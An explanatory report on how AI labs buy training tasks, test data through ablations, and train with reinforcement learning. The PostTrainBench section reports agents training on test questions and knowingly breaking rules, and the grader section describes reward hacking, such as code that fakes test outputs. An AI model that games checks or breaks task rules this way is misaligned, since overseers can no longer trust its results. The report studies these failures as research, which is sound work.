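Most of the difference between Heiner's $15,000 a task and Foody's $1,500 comes from the hours of work, which are 60 for Heiner's task and ten for Foody's. Longer tasks tend to take longer to write and check, so the same money buys fewer of them. Foody says agents mostly do not train on work that takes more than ten hours, and the expense may be one reason. He expects suppliers to start building tasks that would take a person 100 hours or even 1,000.

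### Why buyers discard much of what they buy

In October 2026, Lisha Li of the investment firm a16z interviewed Nathan Lambert for *Can Open Models Keep Up With the AI Frontier?*. *Lessons from Nathan Lambert* quotes him on how laboratories buy training tasks: "you buy in mass, and then you figure out what works". He added that not every purchase succeeds.

Part of the reason is poor workmanship. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. But a well-made task can also fail to help if it is too easy or too hard for the buyer's model, or if it teaches something the model has already learned from other data. The supplier cannot check this in advance without access to the model and its training data.

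If a laboratory buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and finds in trials that only 300 help, it has spent $1 million, or about $3,300 per useful task. It cannot recover the $700,000 it paid for the other 700, but by Mechanize's estimate, leaving them out of training saves $1.7 million in compute. On Greenblatt's view of costs, the saving would be much smaller.

Buying from many suppliers can also lower prices. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants enough competitors in the market to make some kinds of environment a cheap, standard product. The drawback is the work of managing so many contracts. They believe Anthropic now makes suppliers build most environments to its own technical specifications.

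Exclusive rights to tasks cost four or five times as much, and a laboratory that buys them takes a bigger risk because it doesn't know what will work and may never use the tasks. Without exclusive rights, its competitors can buy the same tasks. Foody says that Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly newer laboratories. Models from different companies could therefore improve at the same skills at the same time, even if no company copied another.

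Buyers may be becoming more selective. 硅星人 reported in November 2026 that model developers had begun to calculate the return on their data purchases and test what each one contributes, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be messy.

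## How do laboratories find out which data raises a score?

Laboratories use ablations to find out which training data is useful. They keep most of these trials short because a full training run is so expensive. The Allen Institute has described its ablations for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 in detail.

### A trial run, step by step

The team duplicates a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. It trains one copy on a mixture that includes the new data and the other, the control, for the same number of tokens without the new data, keeping everything else the same. Then it scores both on a development suite, the benchmarks it has chosen to guide its decisions. If the copy with the new data scores higher by more than chance would explain, and does not lose too much on other benchmarks, the team tries the data in a larger run.

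*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on Olmo 3's predecessor, shows why the control matters. The team began its midtraining trials from a checkpoint that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. In one trial, it continued with the same pre-training mixture while lowering the learning rate. The average on a group of multiple-choice tasks still rose from 69.6 to 74.0, and MMLU rose from 59.8 to 61.8. Without a control, a developer who had added a useless dataset to that run would have credited the dataset with both gains.

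In the same OLMo 2 trial, however, the score on 200 development questions from GSM8K fell from 28.5% to 27.0% after extra training without new mathematical data. This makes the Olmo 3 team's later 13.9-point gain on GSM8K from TinyMATH more believable.

The OLMo 2 team then varied the mixture. Higher-quality web pages and reference works raised the average score by 1.2 points on multiple-choice tasks and lowered it by 0.4 on tasks where the model writes out its answer. Mathematical and instruction data raised scores by 19.5 points on the GSM8K questions and 5.7 on the written-answer tasks, but by only 1.7 on the multiple-choice tasks and 1.3 on MMLU. A team that tracked MMLU alone would have had little reason to add this data. The choice of development benchmarks therefore affects which data appears useful and which skills training favours.

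Those trials compared whole mixtures. The Allen Institute's researchers judge a single source with still shorter trials called microanneals ("annealing" is the gradual lowering of the learning rate). The TinyMATH trial, one of these, used about 2.3 billion tokens if it included the whole dataset once and an equal amount of web text. That is a little over 2% of the tokens used in Olmo 3's midtraining, so eighty such trials would need nearly as many tokens as two full midtraining runs.

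Microanneals let many people test sources in parallel, but they cannot show how the sources work together. Two mathematical datasets may each help alone but teach the model the same thing, and when the number of tokens is fixed, adding one source means removing something else. Ettinger and colleagues therefore test complete mixtures later. They check both how good the resulting base model is and how well it responds to post-training, since a mixture could raise the base model's scores without improving the finished assistant.

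Trials on small models may fail to distinguish good data from bad, because a small model may do no better than chance on a hard benchmark, whatever data it has seen. The Olmo team developed substitute measures for such cases. A common one is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model starts choosing that answer. The team also averages scores over clusters of related tasks, adds more questions where results are noisy, and drops some noisy tasks. Dropping them makes decisions more reliable, but skills tested only by the dropped tasks may then have no influence on the choice of data.

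### The best of twenty

Suppose a laboratory tries 20 datasets and scores the 20 resulting models on the same 500-task benchmark. Suppose also that none of the datasets makes any difference, so every model would solve 70% of an unlimited supply of such tasks. On a particular set of 500, chance moves each score up or down, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.0 percentage points. The laboratory picks the model with the highest score. On average, the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks about 3.8 points better than it is.

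The errors are seldom independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to suit this family of models, all 20 scores rise together, and a rise they share does not affect which model comes first. One can split each model's error into a shared part and an individual part. If *ρ* is the correlation between two models' errors, the individual part accounts for a fraction 1 − *ρ* of the variance. Its standard deviation is therefore √(1 − *ρ*) times the full standard error, and the winner's average excess is

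1.87 × 2.05 × √(1 − *ρ*) points.

With a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to 1.9 points. It also grows slowly with the number of candidates.

| Equally good candidates | Excess with independent errors | Excess with correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

Selection of this kind can easily produce the one- or two-point rises that decide many ablations, but it cannot produce a 20-point rise by itself. On the OLMo 2 team's 200 GSM8K questions, the standard error at a score of 28.5% is about 3.2 points. The control run's 1.5-point drop is a difference of three questions and means little, whereas the 19.5-point gain from mathematical and instruction data is a difference of 39 questions.

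Usually some datasets really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the models' true abilities vary as much as the chance errors in their scores, and the errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 20 models leads the average by about 5.4 points on the development tasks, and about half of that lead is real. The laboratory is right to choose that model, but should expect its true ability to be about 2.7 points below its development score.

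### Benchmarks kept out of sight

Testing the winner on new tasks removes this bias because the laboratory did not use them to choose it. The winner came first partly through luck on the original 500 tasks, but on new ones chance is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. In the example where the datasets make no difference, a model that won with 73.8% would score about 70% on 500 new tasks, give or take 2.0 points. The bias returns if the laboratory also uses the new tasks to choose, for example by testing all 20 models on them and picking again.

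In practice, a laboratory makes many such choices. According to Lambert, developers use benchmark scores to choose the data mixture, the training settings and the checkpoint they release. The same bias arises when a company tests several private versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute guarded against this in an earlier post-training project. The team built a development suite of benchmarks that covered every skill it had identified, and a separate unseen suite that covered all of them except safety. It did not look at the unseen scores while choosing data mixtures, algorithms and training settings. Afterwards it could compare scores on the two suites to see how far its decisions had overfitted to the development benchmarks.

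A different benchmark is a harder test than new tasks from the same one. A model can do worse on a different benchmark because luck raised its development score, because its skill is narrow, or because the benchmarks differ. New tasks from the original benchmark check only for luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between Olmo 3's 21-point rise on MATH and its 7.5-point rise on the held-out Deepmind Math. If the team scored its models on all 5,000 MATH test problems, the standard error was about 0.7 points, and the highest-scoring of 80 equally good candidates would have scored less than two points above its true level.

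### Choosing web pages that resemble a benchmark

Repeated ablations gradually shift the training data towards the development suite. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple studied what happens when developers explicitly match the data to benchmarks. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions.

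The main experiment targets ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, and uses more than 14,000 examples, drawn where possible from the benchmarks' training sets rather than their test sets. An embedding model converts each example, and each of 10 million sampled web documents, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content receive similar numbers. For each example, the team ranks the documents from most to least similar. A document's score is its best rank for any example, so a document that closely matches one chemistry question scores higher than one that loosely matches hundreds of questions. In the team's tests, this rule led to a score of 62.2 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for a rule that rewarded average similarity.

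Because ranking every document on the web this way would take too much computation, the team trains a small, fast classifier to recognise the top-scoring tenth of the sample. The team then runs the classifier over the full collection and keeps the 10% of text it rates highest. One of the two collections held 24 trillion tokens.

To measure how much compute BETR saves, the team trained more than 500 models of different sizes. The method matched the scores of the best existing filters with 35% to 55% of the compute, and the scores from unfiltered data with about 21%. Leaked answers do not seem to explain these results, since removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score by only 0.2 points, and even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples.

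The benefit varied widely between benchmarks. Compared with no filtering, BETR cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when particular documents hold the relevant knowledge, which is not the case for interpreting pronouns.

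BETR did worse than an existing filter, DCLM-Baseline, on benchmarks it did not target. The team compared the two by training models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. BETR averaged 66.5 on the ten targeted benchmarks, which was 1.7 points above DCLM-Baseline's 64.8. On 39 other benchmarks, it averaged 44.2, which was 2.1 points below DCLM-Baseline's 46.3. The ranking also reversed on the second collection of web text.

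The choice of targets caused the narrowness more than targeting itself did. When the team used BETR to target the 39 benchmarks instead, the model averaged 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the original ten, about the same as DCLM-Baseline on both sets. Scores on the original ten barely changed as the team increased the number of target benchmarks from one to five, then rose steadily as it added more.

Choosing training data to resemble one benchmark at a time had large effects on scores. Each of these models had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens, and only the selection of documents differed. The model whose data was chosen to resemble HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 15.6% on the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA, while the one whose data was chosen to resemble TriviaQA scored 48.8%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, scores ranged from 26.2% to 53.0%. Data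 chosen for one benchmark did help on closely related ones, so data aimed at ARC-Easy also improved scores on other science tests.

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The team had trained ten models on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and data order, to measure how much scores vary by chance. A larger benchmark cannot remove this variation, and few developers can afford to repeat runs to measure it.

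The experiment is some of the best evidence that data selection alone can make a model's abilities uneven. It does not show that commercial laboratories select data this way, and it covers only English text, without code or post-training. The largest models may also be less affected. In the team's projections, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% for small training runs to 30% for runs with 1,000 times as much compute. Still, explicitly targeting benchmarks may be close to normal practice. DCLM-Baseline's creators chose the examples of good text for their filter by testing candidates against benchmarks, and Mizrahi and colleagues argue that BETR only speeds up this process.

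### Agents that run the whole loop

AI agents can now find data, train on it and test the results by themselves, at least on small models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents from several companies a base model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. The four base models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each was paired with each of seven benchmarks, and the processor cost up to about $30 for each of the 28 combinations.

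In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The model began at 0%. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems from it, and started training on about 203,000 examples. This took too long, so the agent cut the number to 20,000, and the model reached 28.7%. With 30,000 examples and two passes over them, it reached 37.3%, after nine hours and 20 minutes. The agent measured these scores on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, which left only 14 unused problems for an unbiased final score.

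The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the combinations, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. The *PostTrainBench* abstract for the ICML conference reports 27.9% for the best agent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6's models | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
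| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench, easy version (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |

Much of the agents' progress may have come from teaching the models the expected format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and did no training, the base models averaged 18.1%. On most benchmarks, the models Opus 4.6 trained did about as well as these prompted base models, or worse. On GPQA, they scored only 25%, the same as guessing.

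The clear exception is BFCL, which tests whether a model can write a correctly formatted software command. Each benchmark had the same ten-hour limit, yet Opus 4.6's models gained 74 points on BFCL and three on AIME. Gains can therefore be uneven even when developers give every skill equal attention, because some skills need far less training than others.

Models trained by agents also beat the official versions on BFCL. Gemma-3-4B reached 89% after an agent trained it, against 67% for Google's version, and SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. The agents had an easier job because they could sacrifice the model's other abilities, while the companies were building general assistants. Rank and colleagues also count a win on GPQA, where an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33% and Google's version scored 31%. That win may owe more to selection than to skill, because it was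 the best result from many agents and runs, and the standard error with 448 questions is about 2.2 points.

The 89% result also warrants some caution, because the agent that produced it, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained three of the four base models on the test questions in its BFCL runs. A language model checked every run for violations, and any run it flagged received only the base model's score. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can make mistakes.

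Other agents also broke the rules. Several trained on test questions, one submitted a model that its developer had already post-trained, and one used an outside model to write training data after noting that the rules forbade it. The checker flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. More subtly, one agent looked at which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to fix those failures. Rank and colleagues treat this as contamination. Laboratories do much the same with development benchmarks, which is ordinary hill-climbing as long as they then measure the result on something else.

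Later systems search for data more systematically. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one, DataMaster, that keeps a tree of an agent's attempts to prepare data and records the evidence from each attempt for later use.

The agents have also improved, but their results are still uneven. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), a small base model post-trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official version. It scored 93.5% on BFCL, where the official version scored 84.0%, but only 13.6% on creative writing, where the official version scored 49.2%. The model post-trained by Claude Opus 4.8 beat the official version on health advice, by 32.6% to 29.6%, but scored only 47.0% on BFCL.

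## How does reinforcement learning turn a set of tasks into a skill?

A laboratory can train a model on its chosen tasks without worked solutions, because reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. Many open models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

### From eight attempts to one update

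The model picks each token partly at random, so its attempts at a task, or rollouts, differ. GRPO converts the grader's scores for a group of rollouts into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of rollout *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts in the group.

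If a model tries to fix a bug eight times and passes the tests twice, with a pass scoring 1 and a failure 0, its mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failed attempts less likely.

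The rarer a success is among the rollouts, the larger its advantage. A single success among eight rollouts has an advantage of +2.65, and a single success among 64 has +7.94. When seven of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of only +0.38, while the one failure has −2.65.

GRPO limits how much one update can change the model. It stops rewarding a change in a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it uses the group's average score as the baseline.

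Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. A successful bug fix might include a pointless search through the wrong file, and the update reinforces the search along with the fix. Over thousands of groups, such accidents tend to cancel out because pointless searches also appear in failures. A useful habit, such as running the tests before submitting, appears more often in successes. Training on every task also adjusts the same parameters, so a habit that helps on many tasks grows stronger than a trick that helps on one. Practice on separate tasks can therefore add up to a skill. One researcher told Barber and Denain that this is why tasks should resemble each other and draw on common skills.

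DeepSeek tested the algorithm on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. The model sampled 64 answers to each question, and a trained reward model graded them. The score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

### Why tasks have to be within reach

If all eight rollouts fail, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. A group teaches the model something only if its results differ. When each of *G* independent rollouts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of that is

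1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Success rate on the task | Chance that 8 rollouts differ | Chance that 64 rollouts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

At a success rate of 2%, about six in seven groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. Groups of 64 are much more likely to include one. This is consistent with what buyers of training tasks ask for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible. One founder said that a buyer would want to know that another person had solved it without seeing the answer.

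A group of 64 requires eight times as many rollouts as a group of eight, and at a 2% success rate, 27% of groups of 64 still provide no learning signal because every rollout fails.

Developers also retire tasks that have become easy. One interviewee put the threshold at a pass rate of around 70%. The formula does not explain a threshold that low, since even groups of eight answers still give mixed results 94% of the time at that rate. A more likely reason is that these tasks have at most 30 points left to gain, and harder tasks offer more for the same compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that dropping tasks with pass rates above 90% from later passes through the data raised the level that the model's score eventually approached. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead filters individual groups, keeping only those with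 at least one right and one wrong answer (*Reasoning Curriculum*, 2025).

A model can learn to solve tasks during training that it never solves at the start. One person suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 30% of the time, 5% of the time and never, because practice on the easier ones brings the hardest within reach. This works only if the tasks increase gradually in difficulty. A laboratory without tasks of intermediate difficulty will use compute on groups of attempts that all fail. It would first have to raise the success rate in some other way, such as SFT on worked examples.

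The formula therefore predicts uneven gains even from equal effort. A model might succeed on 5% of spreadsheet tasks but only 0.01% of engineering design tasks. If its developer runs the same number of groups of 64 attempts on each, about 96% of the spreadsheet groups will give mixed results, compared with 0.6% of the engineering groups. The developer will have used the same compute on both skills but will have about 150 times as many useful groups for spreadsheets.

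### What a model learns from a faulty grader

GRPO uses only the score, so a wrong solution that the grader accepts gets the same advantage as a right one. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at another bug. One repairs the fault, two add code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and five fail. All three passing attempts have an advantage of +1.29, but two use the shortcut, so the update reinforces it twice as much as the repair. The shortcut may also work on hundreds of other tasks, whereas each real repair needs its own diagnosis. With further training, the model can therefore pass more tests while repairing fewer bugs.

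Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model might search the web for a published solution, or open a later version of the code that already includes the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a task. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Preventing reward hacking has remained a priority even though models have become less prone to it.

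Random grading errors do less damage than errors a model can exploit. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and the grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts at random, then 6.9% of rollouts pass, and about 71% of those passes are wrong. However, nothing systematically distinguishes the wrong attempts that pass from the wrong attempts that fail, so their effects largely cancel over many groups. Correct solutions always pass, so training still favours them, though more slowly than it would with an accurate grader.

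When a grader rejects correct answers because of their form, the model learns the format that the grader accepts. Other graders are accurate but check too little. A researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many different solutions pass the same unit tests, and that some are better designed than others. A clean solution and a clumsy one that both pass have the same advantage, so RL on such tasks can make a model's code pass more tests without making it easier to maintain.

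### Does ease of checking decide what improves first?

Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, argues in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. His examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do include sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but seconds to check. Checking every fact in an essay, by contrast, can take longer than writing it.

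Wei gives five conditions for easy verification, which the blogger NOTA6 summarises in Chinese. The answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score is graded so answers can be ranked. Each condition would matter in GRPO. A laboratory may have to score 64 rollouts on each of thousands of tasks, so checks must be fast and run in bulk. An objective check with little noise gives positive advantages to the right rollouts. A graded score helps with hard tasks because eight failed rollouts that differ in quality can still get different scores.

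*Asymmetry of Verification*, a note by the investment firm Founder Collective on a talk Wei gave at Stanford, uses the law to explain jaggedness. It contrasts competition mathematics, where AI systems excel, with translation from Tlingit, a rare language, where they struggle. The Tlingit example is a poor test of the law because so little text exists in the language that a model would probably translate it badly even if translations were easy to check.

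Written rubrics extend RL to work that no program can check. A language model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. If four draft contracts meet 3, 5, 5 and 7 of ten criteria, their advantages (each score minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation) are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The model can therefore learn from these drafts even though none meets every criterion.

However, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in score produce advantages as large as big differences do. If four drafts are equally good and a noisy judge gives them 6, 6, 7 and 7, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the whole update is noise. A pass/fail test would have given all four the same result and left the model unchanged. Rubric scores therefore need more groups to average out the judge's random errors, and adding groups will not remove a consistent bias,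 such as a preference for long answers.

Rubrics nonetheless raised scores in corporate law in Mercor's training run, though the test tasks may not have been new to the model. Microsoft AI ran RL on helpfulness and safety as well as on science and code, using human preference signals. Both cases are hard to reconcile with a strict version of Wei's law, in which models improve only on tasks with a definite right answer.

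A milder version fits better, in which tasks that are harder to check take more money and effort to improve. But this version is difficult to refute. Wei says that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests, and a rubric is the same kind of preparation. If models improve at legal work, one can say the rubrics made it verifiable, and if they do not, one can say the rubrics were not good enough. A fair test would measure how well graders agree with experts in each field before training, then use the same compute on each field and compare the gains. It would also have to account for the higher price of rubric-graded tasks.

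### What more compute adds

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, studied how scores rise with more RL compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of these problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, they had the model try each of the 1,000 problems 16 times and measured how often it succeeded.

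The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute spent so far, *R*₀ the starting pass rate and *A* the ceiling that the curve approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 2, close to the value for the team's final recipe, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice *C*mid and 94% at four times *C*mid, so most of the later compute adds very little.

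The curve lets a laboratory forecast an expensive run from its early part. In the largest experiment, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the measured pass rates stayed close to the forecast. Methods also differed in their ceilings. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Many other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that led early ended up behind, so a laboratory that compares methods only in short trials can choose the wrong one.

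A larger model also had a higher performance ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time, beat the smaller model's best result using a sixth as much RL compute.

These forecasts concern new problems from the same collection as the training problems. In the main run, scores on a separate competition, AIME 2024, also rose. But in runs that used fewer problems per update, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems kept rising. A developer who watched only the held-out problems would have seen steady progress and kept paying for more training.

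Other laboratories describe a simpler pattern, in which each doubling of RL compute adds roughly the same number of points. Microsoft AI reports this pattern over many thousands of steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports it for Meta's own model. Both reports are consistent with an S-shaped curve, because the middle of such a curve looks almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The line must eventually flatten, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

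Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both curves matched the early data almost perfectly. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable on mathematics but much less so on coding and planning. So far, RL is most predictable on the kind of task that a laboratory trains on.

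### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model's score can rise because it solves problems it never could before, or because it more consistently solves ones it could already sometimes solve, and the score alone does not show which. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, and pass@*k* at large *k* shows what a model can solve given enough tries.

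RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, before RL a model might solve each of a benchmark's two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is then 5%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100% because it almost certainly solves both problems within 256 tries. If after RL it solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

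Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models scored higher at small *k*, but their base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at *k* = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The team concludes that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways to reason.

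A base model with hundreds of attempts could guess some answers, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one rollout with valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. The RL-trained model might also do worse over many tries because RL makes its output less varied, but raising the randomness of its output to match the base model's closed only part of the gap.

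The claim that the base model already contains all the reasoning has weaker support. It rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's solutions, which Yue and colleagues checked on only two problems. They also used public models and training methods from early 2025, and they leave open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a study published a month later, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

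Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the same models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave each up to 1,024 attempts at every problem in a range of benchmarks. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue's team had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model could rarely solve, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a programming benchmark.

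The team also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its responses followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

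Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which RL creates no new strategies and still produces both results. Training makes the strategies that work on the training tasks more likely on similar tasks elsewhere. The trained model therefore solves more new problems that need one of those strategies, if the base model seldom tried it. But it may stop trying strategies that the training tasks never rewarded, even on problems that need them. On this account, the choice of training tasks determines which abilities widen and which narrow, and even a higher pass@1024 is not evidence of a new ability.

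Meta reports that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 during Muse Spark's RL, and takes this as a sign that the model's answers stayed varied. But Yue's team often found that base models scored higher than the RL-trained models only at larger values of *k*. Meta also measured both scores on its training data, and gives no figures in the text.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as an ability than about what is useful. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts helps only someone who can recognise it, so for most users, a model that finds it every time can do something new. The line between a more reliable ability and a new one is even less clear on long tasks. An agent that gets each of 100 dependent steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task in 37%. RL could therefore make an almost impossible task feasible just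 by making existing steps more reliable. Yue and colleagues studied problems that a model answers in a single response, and suggest that training on many-step interaction may be one way past the limit they found.

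## How are separately trained skills combined in one model?

A released model has to solve equations, repair code, search the web and hold a conversation, so a laboratory must combine what RL teaches on many kinds of task in one set of parameters. The simplest way is to mix all the tasks in a single RL run. In several recipes published in 2026, the laboratory instead copies a model and trains each copy further in one domain. It then trains one more model, the student, to imitate these specialists, which is a form of distillation.

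### Why train specialists?

One reason to train skills separately is that they may compete. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes others worse, but gives no figures for it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that a single mixed RL stage balanced the domains well and avoided the forgetting that comes from training on them in turn. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced that stage with distillation, which it said largely avoids the losses common with mixed RL. Both claims could be true, since mixing could be better than training in sequence but worse than distillation, but DeepSeek gives no figures for either.

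The most direct evidence comes from *MOPD* (2026), which compares five ways of combining skills in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The methods were distillation from several specialists, mixed RL, RL on one domain after another, fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs, and merging the specialists' parameters. Distillation beat the next-best method by 5.5 points on a normalised score, and in every domain it closed 91% to 95% of the gap between the student and the specialist. The researchers had proposed the distillation method themselves. Mixed RL could have fallen behind because each skill gets less practice, so the result does not show that skills compete.

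In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA gives that second explanation, arguing that adding environments dilutes the learning signal in each domain. The model's mixed RL stage covered about 15 areas, from terminal use to safety, with a batch size of 8,192 and 16 rollouts per task. If the batch size counts rollouts, each update used 512 tasks, or about 34 per area if they were split evenly. Training longer, with more compute, could make up for dilution but would not remove a conflict between skills.

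Training specialists also lets a laboratory choose the settings that suit each domain. NVIDIA's software-engineering specialist could generate up to 192,000 tokens and take up to 200 turns on a task, while the mixed run had a limit of 48,000 tokens, later raised to 64,000. DeepSeek found that training in mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty, or none, for drifting from the reference model.

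Specialists also let separate teams work in parallel. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert recalls that Olmo 3's post-training strained the Allen Institute's capacity to organise the work, which partly explains its simple recipe. He and Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 with him, think specialists make it easier to add people. Lambert also notes that papers are never very explicit about how a laboratory's organisation shapes its recipe. *MOPD* lists parallel development as an advantage but does not measure the time saved.

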